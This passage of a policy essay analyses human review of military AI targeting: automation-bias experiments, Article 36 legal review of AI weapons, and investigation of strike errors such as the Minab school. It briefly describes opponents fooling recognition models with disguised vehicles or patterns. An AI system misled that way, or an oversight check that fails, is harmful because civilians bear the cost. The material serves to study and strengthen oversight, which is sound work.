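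What the reviewer can see matters as much as the time available. A useful check requires the dated image, a second source, a view of who else is nearby, the model's record in similar conditions, and a way to answer "unsure" that delays the strike. Even then, the reviewer can check only what appears on the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one from a commander whose options the software has already narrowed. More careful reading won't help the second commander, who can't compare the recommendation with a target that the system left out.

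Ramos's case shows that a human check can fail even with good people and several sources. In Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wouldn't let it make the decision.

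Reviewers who doubt the software's recommendation also have a career reason to approve it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* points out that a commander who overrules the software and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows it can claim to have used the most advanced tool available.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the usual explanation for weak checks, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest test of it in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times, and then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice said to come from either an AI or a human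 analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

They switched 23 per cent of the time. Among people who received advice from the AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who had done well during practice also relied less on the advice.

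These rates include switches after correct advice, which are good decisions, so they are not error rates. A group that switches more often may be either more gullible or better at using help. The participants were also civilians with nothing at stake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors. In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough information to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

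The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust of AI. The totals suggest that it covers all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched a participant's correct first answer, leaving no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues note that they can't separate distrust from participants' confidence in their first answers.

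Too much distrust of an automated system can kill people. They cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Relying on testing is sensible, but it means that an exaggerated claim about testing could mislead trained officers more than it misleads the public. The comparison also has weaknesses. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52.

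The newest evidence is *Black Box Warfare*, by Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 personnel in the Israeli military, which already uses such systems. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, though more detailed information removed the difference. He found no automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

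A higher approval rate is an improvement only if the targets are lawful. A detailed but wrong explanation makes the check worse if it persuades a reviewer to approve a strike they would have rejected when given only vague information.

An Australian team got a less dramatic result with software that labels people and objects on a screen. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without the labels (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference.

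These studies undermine the claim that soldiers inevitably approve whatever a computer recommends. They provide much less evidence about how a reviewer performs in the third hour of a shift. In the aircraft task, half the advice was wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert over their ten rounds. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' task also differed from the job of the officer who approved one Maven detection after another, so an army that wants to know how often its reviewers catch errors has to measure this in that job.

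### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine could change what the human check involves. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine's new chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which a person starts each action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

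The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This statement describes current practice, while the chapter describes the future, so the statement doesn't contradict the doctrine. It doesn't specify which decisions count as critical.

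If a reviewer gets through only 100 of the drone's 194 alerts before the deadline, the other 94 strikes wait if each one needs approval. Under monitoring, where strikes go ahead unless the reviewer objects, all 94 go ahead and about 48 of them hit civilian vehicles. A reviewer who is monitoring also has to notice errors without being asked for a decision. Kahn and colleagues could not test how often people miss errors in that situation, so their encouraging results for cadets don't carry over to monitoring.

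The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a congressional hearing for 16 September 2026. Witnesses there warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported on a letter in which Democratic lawmakers expressed fear that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose models it used in its Iran operations, after the company insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

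The case for letting weapons fire without human approval is strongest in missile defence. A sea-skimming missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. That is roughly the range of the Phalanx, an automatic gun that warships use as a last defence, so waiting five seconds for approval could use up the whole engagement. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. The Navy blamed the captain and his officers for failing to ready the ship's defences, so the case shows the danger of slow human responses more than the danger of requiring human approval, but it does show that failing to fire can be fatal.

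Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts this argument for defence. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, but would exempt defensive systems that must respond faster and let commanders seek waivers. It argues that people can't understand a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven. Part of the evidence comes from a study of drivers in automated cars, who could see the road and had no reason to suspect deception. The group also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less can't properly assess and override a recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on one's own aircraft, but it is too short to find out whether a school has reopened.

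Most targets on a long list don't require such haste. A headquarters building will still be there after an hour's review, so the attacker loses little by waiting. A mobile launcher may drive away, so a commander has to weigh the risk of missing it against the risk of striking the wrong target. The time available for a check therefore depends on the target, and an army that sets one pace for its whole list will skip checks it has time for.

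Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about errors. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back because they couldn't find or strike everything. He imagines a human process that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that identifies fifty in a day. A reviewer who caught every error would still approve all fifty. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest presuming a strike illegal if software helped to select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. A fixed number would be easy to apply, but he concedes that it could reward a defender for placing more civilians around its soldiers.

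## Legal review and the decision to field

Before an army fields a weapon, someone has to decide whether the army may use it at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I makes part of that decision a legal duty. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The army can't use a weapon that is prohibited in all circumstances, and if it is prohibited only in some, the reviewers have to identify those circumstances so that commanders can avoid them.

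### Whom the duty binds

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, in peacetime as well as in war. Few seem to comply; *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries review new weapons. Israel and the United States are the only states outside the Protocol known to do so. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare.

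States outside the Protocol have a practical reason to review weapons, because customary law forbids them to use indiscriminate ones and it makes sense to check before buying a weapon in large numbers. Buchan thinks they also have a legal duty to do so. All states have joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which oblige them to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and in his view a state can't do that without checking a weapon before fielding it. The duty he describes is narrower than the one in Article 36, which starts when a state first studies a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state.

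Article 36 doesn't specify who should carry out the review. It can be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could get the technical help needed to review an AI system. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell how thorough they are. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that there was little state practice to learn from and no standard method. Experts from eight states met in Sydney in 2024 to work on the problem, as Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Several of the same lawyers have since written a guide to good practice. Two of them, Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, previewed it in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial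 Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

### Reviewing an armed drone

Suppose an army wants to put the drone camera's recognition model into an armed drone. The commander will mark an area on a map, and the drone will search it for an hour and attack armoured vehicles without further approval. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that reviewers must examine a targeting sensor built into a missile along with the rest of the missile. By the same reasoning, a review of the drone has to cover the recognition model as well as the warhead.

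The reviewers start with the weapon's intended use, because Article 36 concerns normal or expected use and not every possible misuse. They and the testers need the same written statement of that use. The reviewers then look for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts such a weapon. No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as a class, so they go on to general rules, above all the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific target.

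To assess the evidence, the reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they must understand how the developers trained the model and what the tests measured. They can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another state's approval, because the buyer has to decide for itself. In a hypothetical example, tests show that the drone mistakes 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks over dry farmland and 4 per cent over snow. If it meets 20 civilian vehicles on each flight, then in 25 flights it would mistakenly attack about one over farmland and about 20 over snow. The law doesn't determine whether one such attack in 25 flights is acceptable, but it would be hard to argue that the army can direct this drone at tanks over snow.

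The reviewers also list the countermeasures an opponent is likely to use, such as nets, decoys and false navigation signals, and check whether the tests included them. If not, they can ask for more tests or limit their approval to places where the untested countermeasures are unlikely.

Conditions on use let a commander apply the findings. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. He would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they use it only in the first situation. For the drone, the checklist might prohibit flights over snow, require a check of the roads within the past hour, and require the drone to stop after two attacks until a person has looked at the results. These conditions belong in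 the operating procedures, because a soldier about to launch a drone won't look up a legal opinion. They also have to refer to things the soldier can see, because someone who has never seen the test data can't follow an instruction like "Use only in conditions similar to the test data."

If the engineers can't show that the drone is predictable enough, the reviewers can restrict it to defence or require direct human control. If neither restriction is enough, they have to reject it. Goussac and Liivoja write that a finding that normal use would be unlawful should override all advice in favour of the weapon. If the reviewers find that normal use would be lawful, the army can still reject the weapon for other reasons, such as cost or poor performance.

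The approval should state which changes require a new review, such as a new type of target, a new region or a retrained model.

### Software that only advises

A drone that fires is clearly a weapon. Lawyers disagree about decision-support systems, which can lead to the same strike.

Buchan thinks Article 36 covers software that helps to choose targets. Of his three Israeli examples, Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel marks buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks a marked person to his home. None of them fires anything, but a common definition of a "means of warfare" includes equipment that has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Software that finds a force's targets has such an impact, unlike software that only helps a pilot to navigate. Buchan thinks Article 36 applies even if an officer makes the final decision. He writes that a review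 of Where's Daddy? must warn commanders that attacks on people at home risk excessive civilian harm, and require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack.

Sari and Evans disagree in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (2026). They analyse a fictional system from a British government teaching kit, which recommends a strike based on flawed data about where civilians are. In their view, the system is not a means of attack, because it injures nobody and no weapon needs it to work. It is not a method of attack either, because it doesn't affect how the strike is carried out. They compare it to a computer used to make slides for a commander's briefing. They would classify it differently if other units struck its targets without a human decision in between, because automating the decision to attack would itself be a method. On their view, the same program could therefore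 come under Article 36 if a headquarters only monitored its targets instead of approving them.

Buchan's reading fits the treaty better. Sari and Evans base their analysis on the phrase "means and methods of attack" in Article 57, then apply the result to Article 36, which uses the broader word "warfare". The comparison with slides is also weak, because slides show a commander targets that other people have found, whereas Lavender helps find them. But even a broad reading of Article 36 would not bring the Maven Smart System under review, because the United States is not bound by the article and its own policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems".

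Goussac and Liivoja would spend less time on these definitions and favour an approach developed by Damian Copeland, an Australian colonel and legal scholar. Reviewers list the software's functions and check the ones that international law regulates. Choosing targets is heavily regulated, for example, while scheduling truck repairs mostly isn't. This is the most practical solution, because a family in a wrongly targeted house is in the same danger whether or not the software is legally a means of warfare. Sari and Evans could accept it too, since they don't want advisory software to go unchecked and stress that the commander who relies on it still has to verify the target.

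### A model that changes after approval

Most states that review weapons review them again after a modification. In Belgium, even adding an accessory to an approved weapon can require a new review if it alters the weapon's function, according to an account on the ICRC's law and policy blog. This works well for hardware because people can see the accessory, but retraining a neural network leaves no such visible sign. Some models also keep learning in the field, so the version that reviewers approved may change as early as its first use. An army can prevent this by freezing the model, but then the model can't adapt when the opponent does.

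Buchan would require a new review only after a "material" change, such as modifying software that defends a network so that it pursues intruders into the enemy's network. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. He rejects continuous review of AI weapons, which Australia's official guide comes close to adopting for autonomous ones. Only tests can show whether retraining has changed a model materially, so the reviewers could write those tests into the original approval. The army would have to send the model back for review if its false alarm rate after retraining exceeded a stated limit in any approved condition, but the lawyers would not have to examine every update.

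A rule that requires a new review when the system changes does not cover the case in which the system stays the same but people learn something new about it. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, imagines drones that have passed extensive tests, including tests with local clothing. During a one-month operation they kill several civilians because the model makes errors when a traditional pattern appears at one particular angle. Several platoons have the same problem, but each treats its case as an isolated accident. The weakness was there from the start, so the rule would not trigger a new review.

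Kwik therefore proposes that reviewers treat every approval as provisional. They would keep reviewing systems after fielding, collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval as soon as they learned something important. For the drones, they might ban flights in regions where people wear such patterns. His second example is a language model that gives hasty and less accurate advice when officers phrase their questions urgently. He thinks it would be reasonable to withdraw that model's approval altogether, since its users' moods may affect its answers in other ways too.

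Applied to the armed drone, the two approaches would give these results:

| Event after approval | New review only after a material change | Repeated assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fits a lighter battery | No | No, unless flights reveal a problem |
| Developers retrain the model for snow | Yes, if its performance changes materially | Yes |
| Crews find that it mistakes a local type of harvester for a tank | No, because the drone is the same | Yes, perhaps with a ban on flights at harvest time |

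Kwik presents his proposal as best practice and accepts that existing law doesn't require it. It has a precedent in Belgium, which already re-evaluates a weapon when relevant new information appears after the review. The main obstacles are cost and time. Most states don't seem to manage even one review, and Kwik expects revised approvals would often come too late for a problem that unfolds within a month. He therefore also proposes that units report errors to each other and to their superiors during the operation, so that someone notices if, for example, four platoons have the same accident.

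### An opponent who misleads the system

Buchan counts attacks by an opponent among the reasons AI is hard to review. In one of his examples, an attacker alters the appearance of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

Reviewers only have to consider a drone's normal use, but this includes flying over people who are trying to deceive it, because opponents hide, build decoys and jam signals in almost every war. The misuse that reviewers can ignore is misuse by the drone's own army, not such a trick by the enemy. Kwik argues that armies should assume their opponents will look for weaknesses in an AI system, and Directive 3000.09 rests on the same assumption.

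Lawyers have less to consider than testers do, because a net that hides a tank from the drone is a military problem and becomes a legal one only if it puts civilians at greater risk. Nets can do this indirectly, as when they raised the civilian share of the alerts from the drone over 10,000 vehicles. A disguised school bus endangers civilians directly. For each foreseeable trick, the reviewers should therefore ask whether it makes an attack on civilians more likely and whether the user could notice it in time. If it makes an attack more likely and the user could not notice it in time, they need to attach a condition such as confirmation by a second sensor.

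Article 36 can reasonably require reviewers to consider countermeasures that opponents already use and to ask the attack team what it tried, but not to think of every possible trick, which no reviewer could do. An enemy who disguises a bus to draw fire onto it would also be breaking the law, but the attacking force must still take feasible steps to verify the target.

### Suppliers and the buyer's requirements

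Article 36 binds states, but private companies develop most of the software. Sari and Evans point out that a company that designs an AI weapon at its own expense has no duty to review it. Other laws affect companies. In Britain, a company's staff could commit a crime by knowingly helping to launch a disproportionate attack, and the government must refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product for serious violations. But these laws mainly govern how a product is used, so they have little influence on its design. Article 36 also doesn't prohibit a state from developing a weapon it could never lawfully use.

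When a defence ministry specifies what it wants and pays a company to develop it, its lawyers can review the design early. The British ministry, for example, carries out its first legal review when it commits money to developing a capability, while the design is still open. But many AI companies now use private investment to build a product before they have a military customer. One of them, the American company Anduril, advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". The ministry's lawyers may first see such a product when it is almost finished.

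If legal reviewers find a problem with a product, the Ministry of Defence has to pay for a redesign, restrict the product so much that it loses much of its value, or give it up. Sari and Evans expect that the more the army needs the product, the stronger the pressure will be to interpret the law generously. Most British AI firms are small and have no experts in the law of armed conflict. The ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, doesn't help them much. It has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and tells companies to get their own legal advice. Sari and Evans point out that a company can't decide for the United Kingdom what its obligations are. They want the ministry to work out those obligations, turn them into performance requirements for particular uses, and explain these to companies early.

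Such requirements belong in the contract. For the armed drone, the army could specify a maximum false alarm rate for each type of terrain, with and without nets, and require an "unsure" output for doubtful vehicles. It could also demand the complete test results, notice of every retraining, and the right to test each update before installing it. The terms on access to test results need particular care, because Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets sometimes stop companies from sharing information that reviewers need.

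A contract needs numbers, but the law doesn't provide any. Sari and Evans note that nobody agrees whether a "high" level of certainty about a target means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Any figure in the contract is therefore the buyer's own judgement, and a drone that meets it may still be unlawful to use in a particular place. Even so, the company can design for an imperfect figure, and the reviewers can check whether the drone meets it.

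### The American case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the opposite priority in an AI strategy issued by the Department of War (2026) on 9 January. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "imperfect alignment", but the term usually means that a system doesn't do quite what its users want. The strategy lists testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

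A serious argument for this is that slow approval can also lead to deaths, such as those of soldiers killed by a drone that a weapon still in testing could have stopped. Test results can also be out of date by the time the army approves a weapon. The strategy therefore calls for putting systems in operators' hands, gathering feedback within days and issuing updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". An army that can correct an error in a week can accept more errors at the start than one that needs two years.

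This argument depends on the army noticing its errors. The strategy requires officials to measure how quickly they deploy systems, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions, but it doesn't mention error rates or civilian harm. A drone that mistakes harvesters for tanks could score well on speed of deployment and use.

The strategy also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The case for this clause is that an elected government should decide how to fight within the law, and that a company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation in the middle of a war. But some suppliers' limits are statements about performance. Anthropic, for example, insisted that its technology was not reliable enough for fully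 autonomous weapons, a claim the Pentagon could have tested. The Pentagon is free to overrule such warnings, but it should first find out whether they are true.

"Any lawful use" also makes the legal review more important. Whether a use of a model is lawful depends partly on how well the model performs in that use, so someone has to examine the evidence of its performance. If the supplier can no longer refuse a use it considers unsafe, refusing is left mainly to the government's own lawyers and testers.

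### What an untested weapon costs

Even a military that cares only about winning has reason to test its weapons. A well-known example is the Mark 14 torpedo, which American submarines carried into the Second World War. The Navy had tested its magnetic detonator with only two live shots, both in 1926, and one had failed. In combat the torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or struck ships without exploding. The Navy's ordnance bureau blamed the crews until submariners fired some torpedoes through a fishing net in 1942 and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. Fixing that fault exposed others, and the Navy didn't have a dependable torpedo until late 1943.

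The crews learned from use, as the American strategy recommends, but it took them almost two years, and they lost many chances to sink enemy ships. Firing a few torpedoes through a net before the war would have revealed the first fault, and would have cost only the torpedoes. AI systems can fail in similar ways. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected Project Maven's first models got no benefit from having them early. An opponent who finds a flaw in a recognition model can exploit it against every drone that uses the model.

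Legal problems can also reduce military strength. If an army buys 5,000 drones and its lawyers then restrict them to fair weather, the army has a gap in its defences every winter. The ICRC, quoted in Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, describes legal reviews partly as a way to make sure that armies don't use new weapons "prematurely", and commanders who want those weapons to work have much the same interest.

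### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum that applied his preference for speed to weapons against small drones. He had already ordered weapons boards in July 2025 to answer requests to arm drones within 30 days, as Fox News reported. Under the new memorandum, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, doesn't need an extensive review. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval so that troops can use the system before the paperwork is complete. An approval or test result from one service should speed up approval in another that faces the same threat.

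Ten days may be enough for the legal work itself. The period begins only when the lawyers have the required information, so the limit doesn't shorten the tests, but it makes the definition of "required information" very important. Lawyers can do a proper review in ten days if they may insist on results for each type of terrain. More time would not help if they receive only a sales brochure and a safety certificate.

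Counter-drone weapons are also a good candidate for speed. They usually attack machines, often above the army's own base, and every week of delay leaves the base exposed. Suppose ten attack drones approach a base each month and its present guns stop six. A new automatic gun would stop nine if its software works in local conditions, but only four if it doesn't. The commander thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it works, and a month of tests would settle the question. Compared with keeping the old guns for a year, the expected results are:

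| Decision | Extra drones stopped in a year |
|---|---|
| Field the new gun now and never test it | 24 |
| Test it for a month, then field it only if it works | about 26 |
| Field it now, test it during the first month, and withdraw it if it fails | about 28 |

With these invented figures, interim approval is the best choice and skipping the tests is the worst. But if the commander puts the chance that the gun works below 40 per cent, fielding it before the tests does more harm than good. The result also depends on the army withdrawing a gun that fails, which is hard once troops rely on it. An interim approval should therefore end on a fixed date unless someone renews it based on new evidence.

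The table counts only drones and leaves out the risk that the gun shoots down an ambulance helicopter. An army can't treat four more drones as compensation for that. No such calculation can make it lawful to use a gun that nobody can direct at a specific target.

Some of the memorandum's other rules may weaken the reviews. An officer who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. This should prevent lazy refusals, but it also gives an officer with honest doubts a reason to approve. Sharing test results between services saves time, but a test of recognition software at a desert base may not predict how well it works on a coast with many seagulls.

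Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Recording the risk of waiting is sensible, provided someone also records the risk of approving a system that later fails. The corrected version sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. It also drops a sentence about that deputy helping to coordinate a "fielding review". The Pentagon hasn't explained the changes, which may be purely administrative. But the task force exists to get counter-drone weapons to troops, so its lawyer may feel more pressure to approve them than a lawyer in the general counsel's office would.

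The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may also change how the Pentagon buys drones. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Creating this four-star headquarters requires a law. Vincent reports that by the end of December 2026 the planners intend to talk to Congress about powers to buy equipment, and that they intend to propose a commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress doesn't act, the planners write, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

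A single buyer could improve legal review. The services now follow separate standards of evidence, but one command could write the same requirements into every drone contract and give its lawyers the results in a standard form. It could also repeat a bad requirement across the whole force. The schedule is so short that its officers may have to write their first contracts before they have any experience of their own to help them set the required figures.

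## Investigating an error and deciding who answers for it

When a strike hits the wrong people, investigators have to find out why before anyone can decide who is responsible. The source data may have been wrong, the model may have misread good data, or the opponent may have deceived the system. A person who should have caught the error may have missed it. Everyone may also have acted lawfully on what they knew, even though the result was terrible. Several of these explanations can be true of the same strike.

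### How to separate the causes

Suppose a drone strike destroys a bus. The investigator compares the system's inputs with what other sources showed that day. If the target came from an old database entry, the recognition model may not have contributed to the error.

If the inputs were sound, engineers run the same version of the model on the saved video with the same settings. If it labels the bus a tank again, the model misclassified the bus. If it labels the bus correctly, the saved video may differ from what the model received, or someone may have changed the software. One rerun isn't enough for a language model, because its answers vary from run to run. If it recommends the wrong target in 3 runs out of 100, a single rerun has a 97 per cent chance of not reproducing the error.

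To test for deception, engineers can cover an odd square on the bus's roof with a plain colour and run the model again. If the label changes to "bus", the square caused the error. That doesn't prove anyone intended the error, since the square may be an advertisement. Finding the same square on five other vehicles would be better evidence of intent.

To assess the human check, the investigator reconstructs what the reviewer saw on screen and asks whether it could have exposed the mistake. If the reviewer had ten seconds and one blurred picture, the fault lies mostly with whoever designed the check. Finally, a commander may approve an attack on a real tank on an empty road, and then a bus comes round the bend just before impact. If the commander took all feasible precautions, the decision was lawful despite its terrible outcome, and the investigator must not judge it with hindsight.

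| Possible cause | Question that tests it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source data | Did anyone have better information at the time? | Every input with its source and date; corrections and comments in other databases |
| Model error | Does the same model repeat the mistake on the same data? | Saved sensor data; exact model version and settings; scores and threshold |
| Deception | Does the error disappear without the suspicious pattern or signal? | Unprocessed images and radio recordings; position logs; history of the training data; debris |
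| Failed human check | Could the reviewer have seen the error? | Everything on the screen, including scores; time taken; each approval or objection, with names |
| Lawful decision, bad outcome | Did people do what was feasible at the time? | Orders; legal advice; estimate of civilian harm; options considered; launch and impact times |

Before a strike, an army has to arrange to keep the records an investigation would need. If it overwrites its video after a week, or updates a model without saving the old version, its engineers can't rerun the same model on the same video.

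### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on the inside border of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound.

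The evidence that the strike was American is strong. Within days, two US officials said military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary internal investigation had found the US responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested Iran was to blame.

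Iranian death tolls vary. Iran's ambassador in Geneva said at first that 150 students had died. State media later put the total at 168 people, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 had died. The American outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, after its reporters spoke to parents, teachers and firefighters. Amnesty also gives 156.

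The US government has not published its own figure. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that an Iranian-American journalist objected in March that every number came from the Iranian regime. But Human Rights Watch had matched some names on the lists of victims to details on body bags and coffins. There is therefore good evidence that about 150 or more people, most of them children, were killed. The exact number is less certain because the outside counts may partly depend on the same Iranian lists.

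The fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the investigation. They said the main intelligence database still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

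The old record went into the Maven Smart System, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and the planners had decided not to involve the group.

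It is unclear whether such a review would have caught the error, but removing even an imperfect check can let many more errors through. If three independent checks each catch half of the bad records, one bad record in eight gets past all three. Removing one check doubles that to one in four.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gave a different explanation in September. It said the United States acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ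 on who should have checked what. An old record could explain why planners thought the building was military, and a report about a commander could explain why they chose to hit it.

No public evidence shows that a recognition model mistook the school for a military building. According to the officials, the error was in the record before it reached Maven. They also allege that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why the staff expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials' allegation and Palantir's denial can both be true, because software can work as its makers intended while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform.

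To establish that AI contributed, an investigator would need Maven's logs, which should show whether the software ranked the site or merely displayed it, what scores or warnings appeared, and how long each person spent on it. The investigator would also have to ask whether the same staff would have caught the old record without the software. Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had such tools. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA blamed a faulty method of locating the intended target and databases that still listed the embassy at its former address, an explanation China has never accepted. Since Minab, Palantir has added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. One person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. This suggests that the check is useful, but it doesn't show that the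 check would have prevented the strike on the school.

Accounts of the timing of the explosions also conflict, though the launch records would show which is right. A weapons expert consulted by Reuters thought the strikes on the school and compound were simultaneous or nearly so, and Drop Site's witnesses describe explosions in quick succession. But a photo caption in the Fox News article mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the caption is right, someone may have had time to notice the children and suspend the later strike, as Article 57 would then have required.

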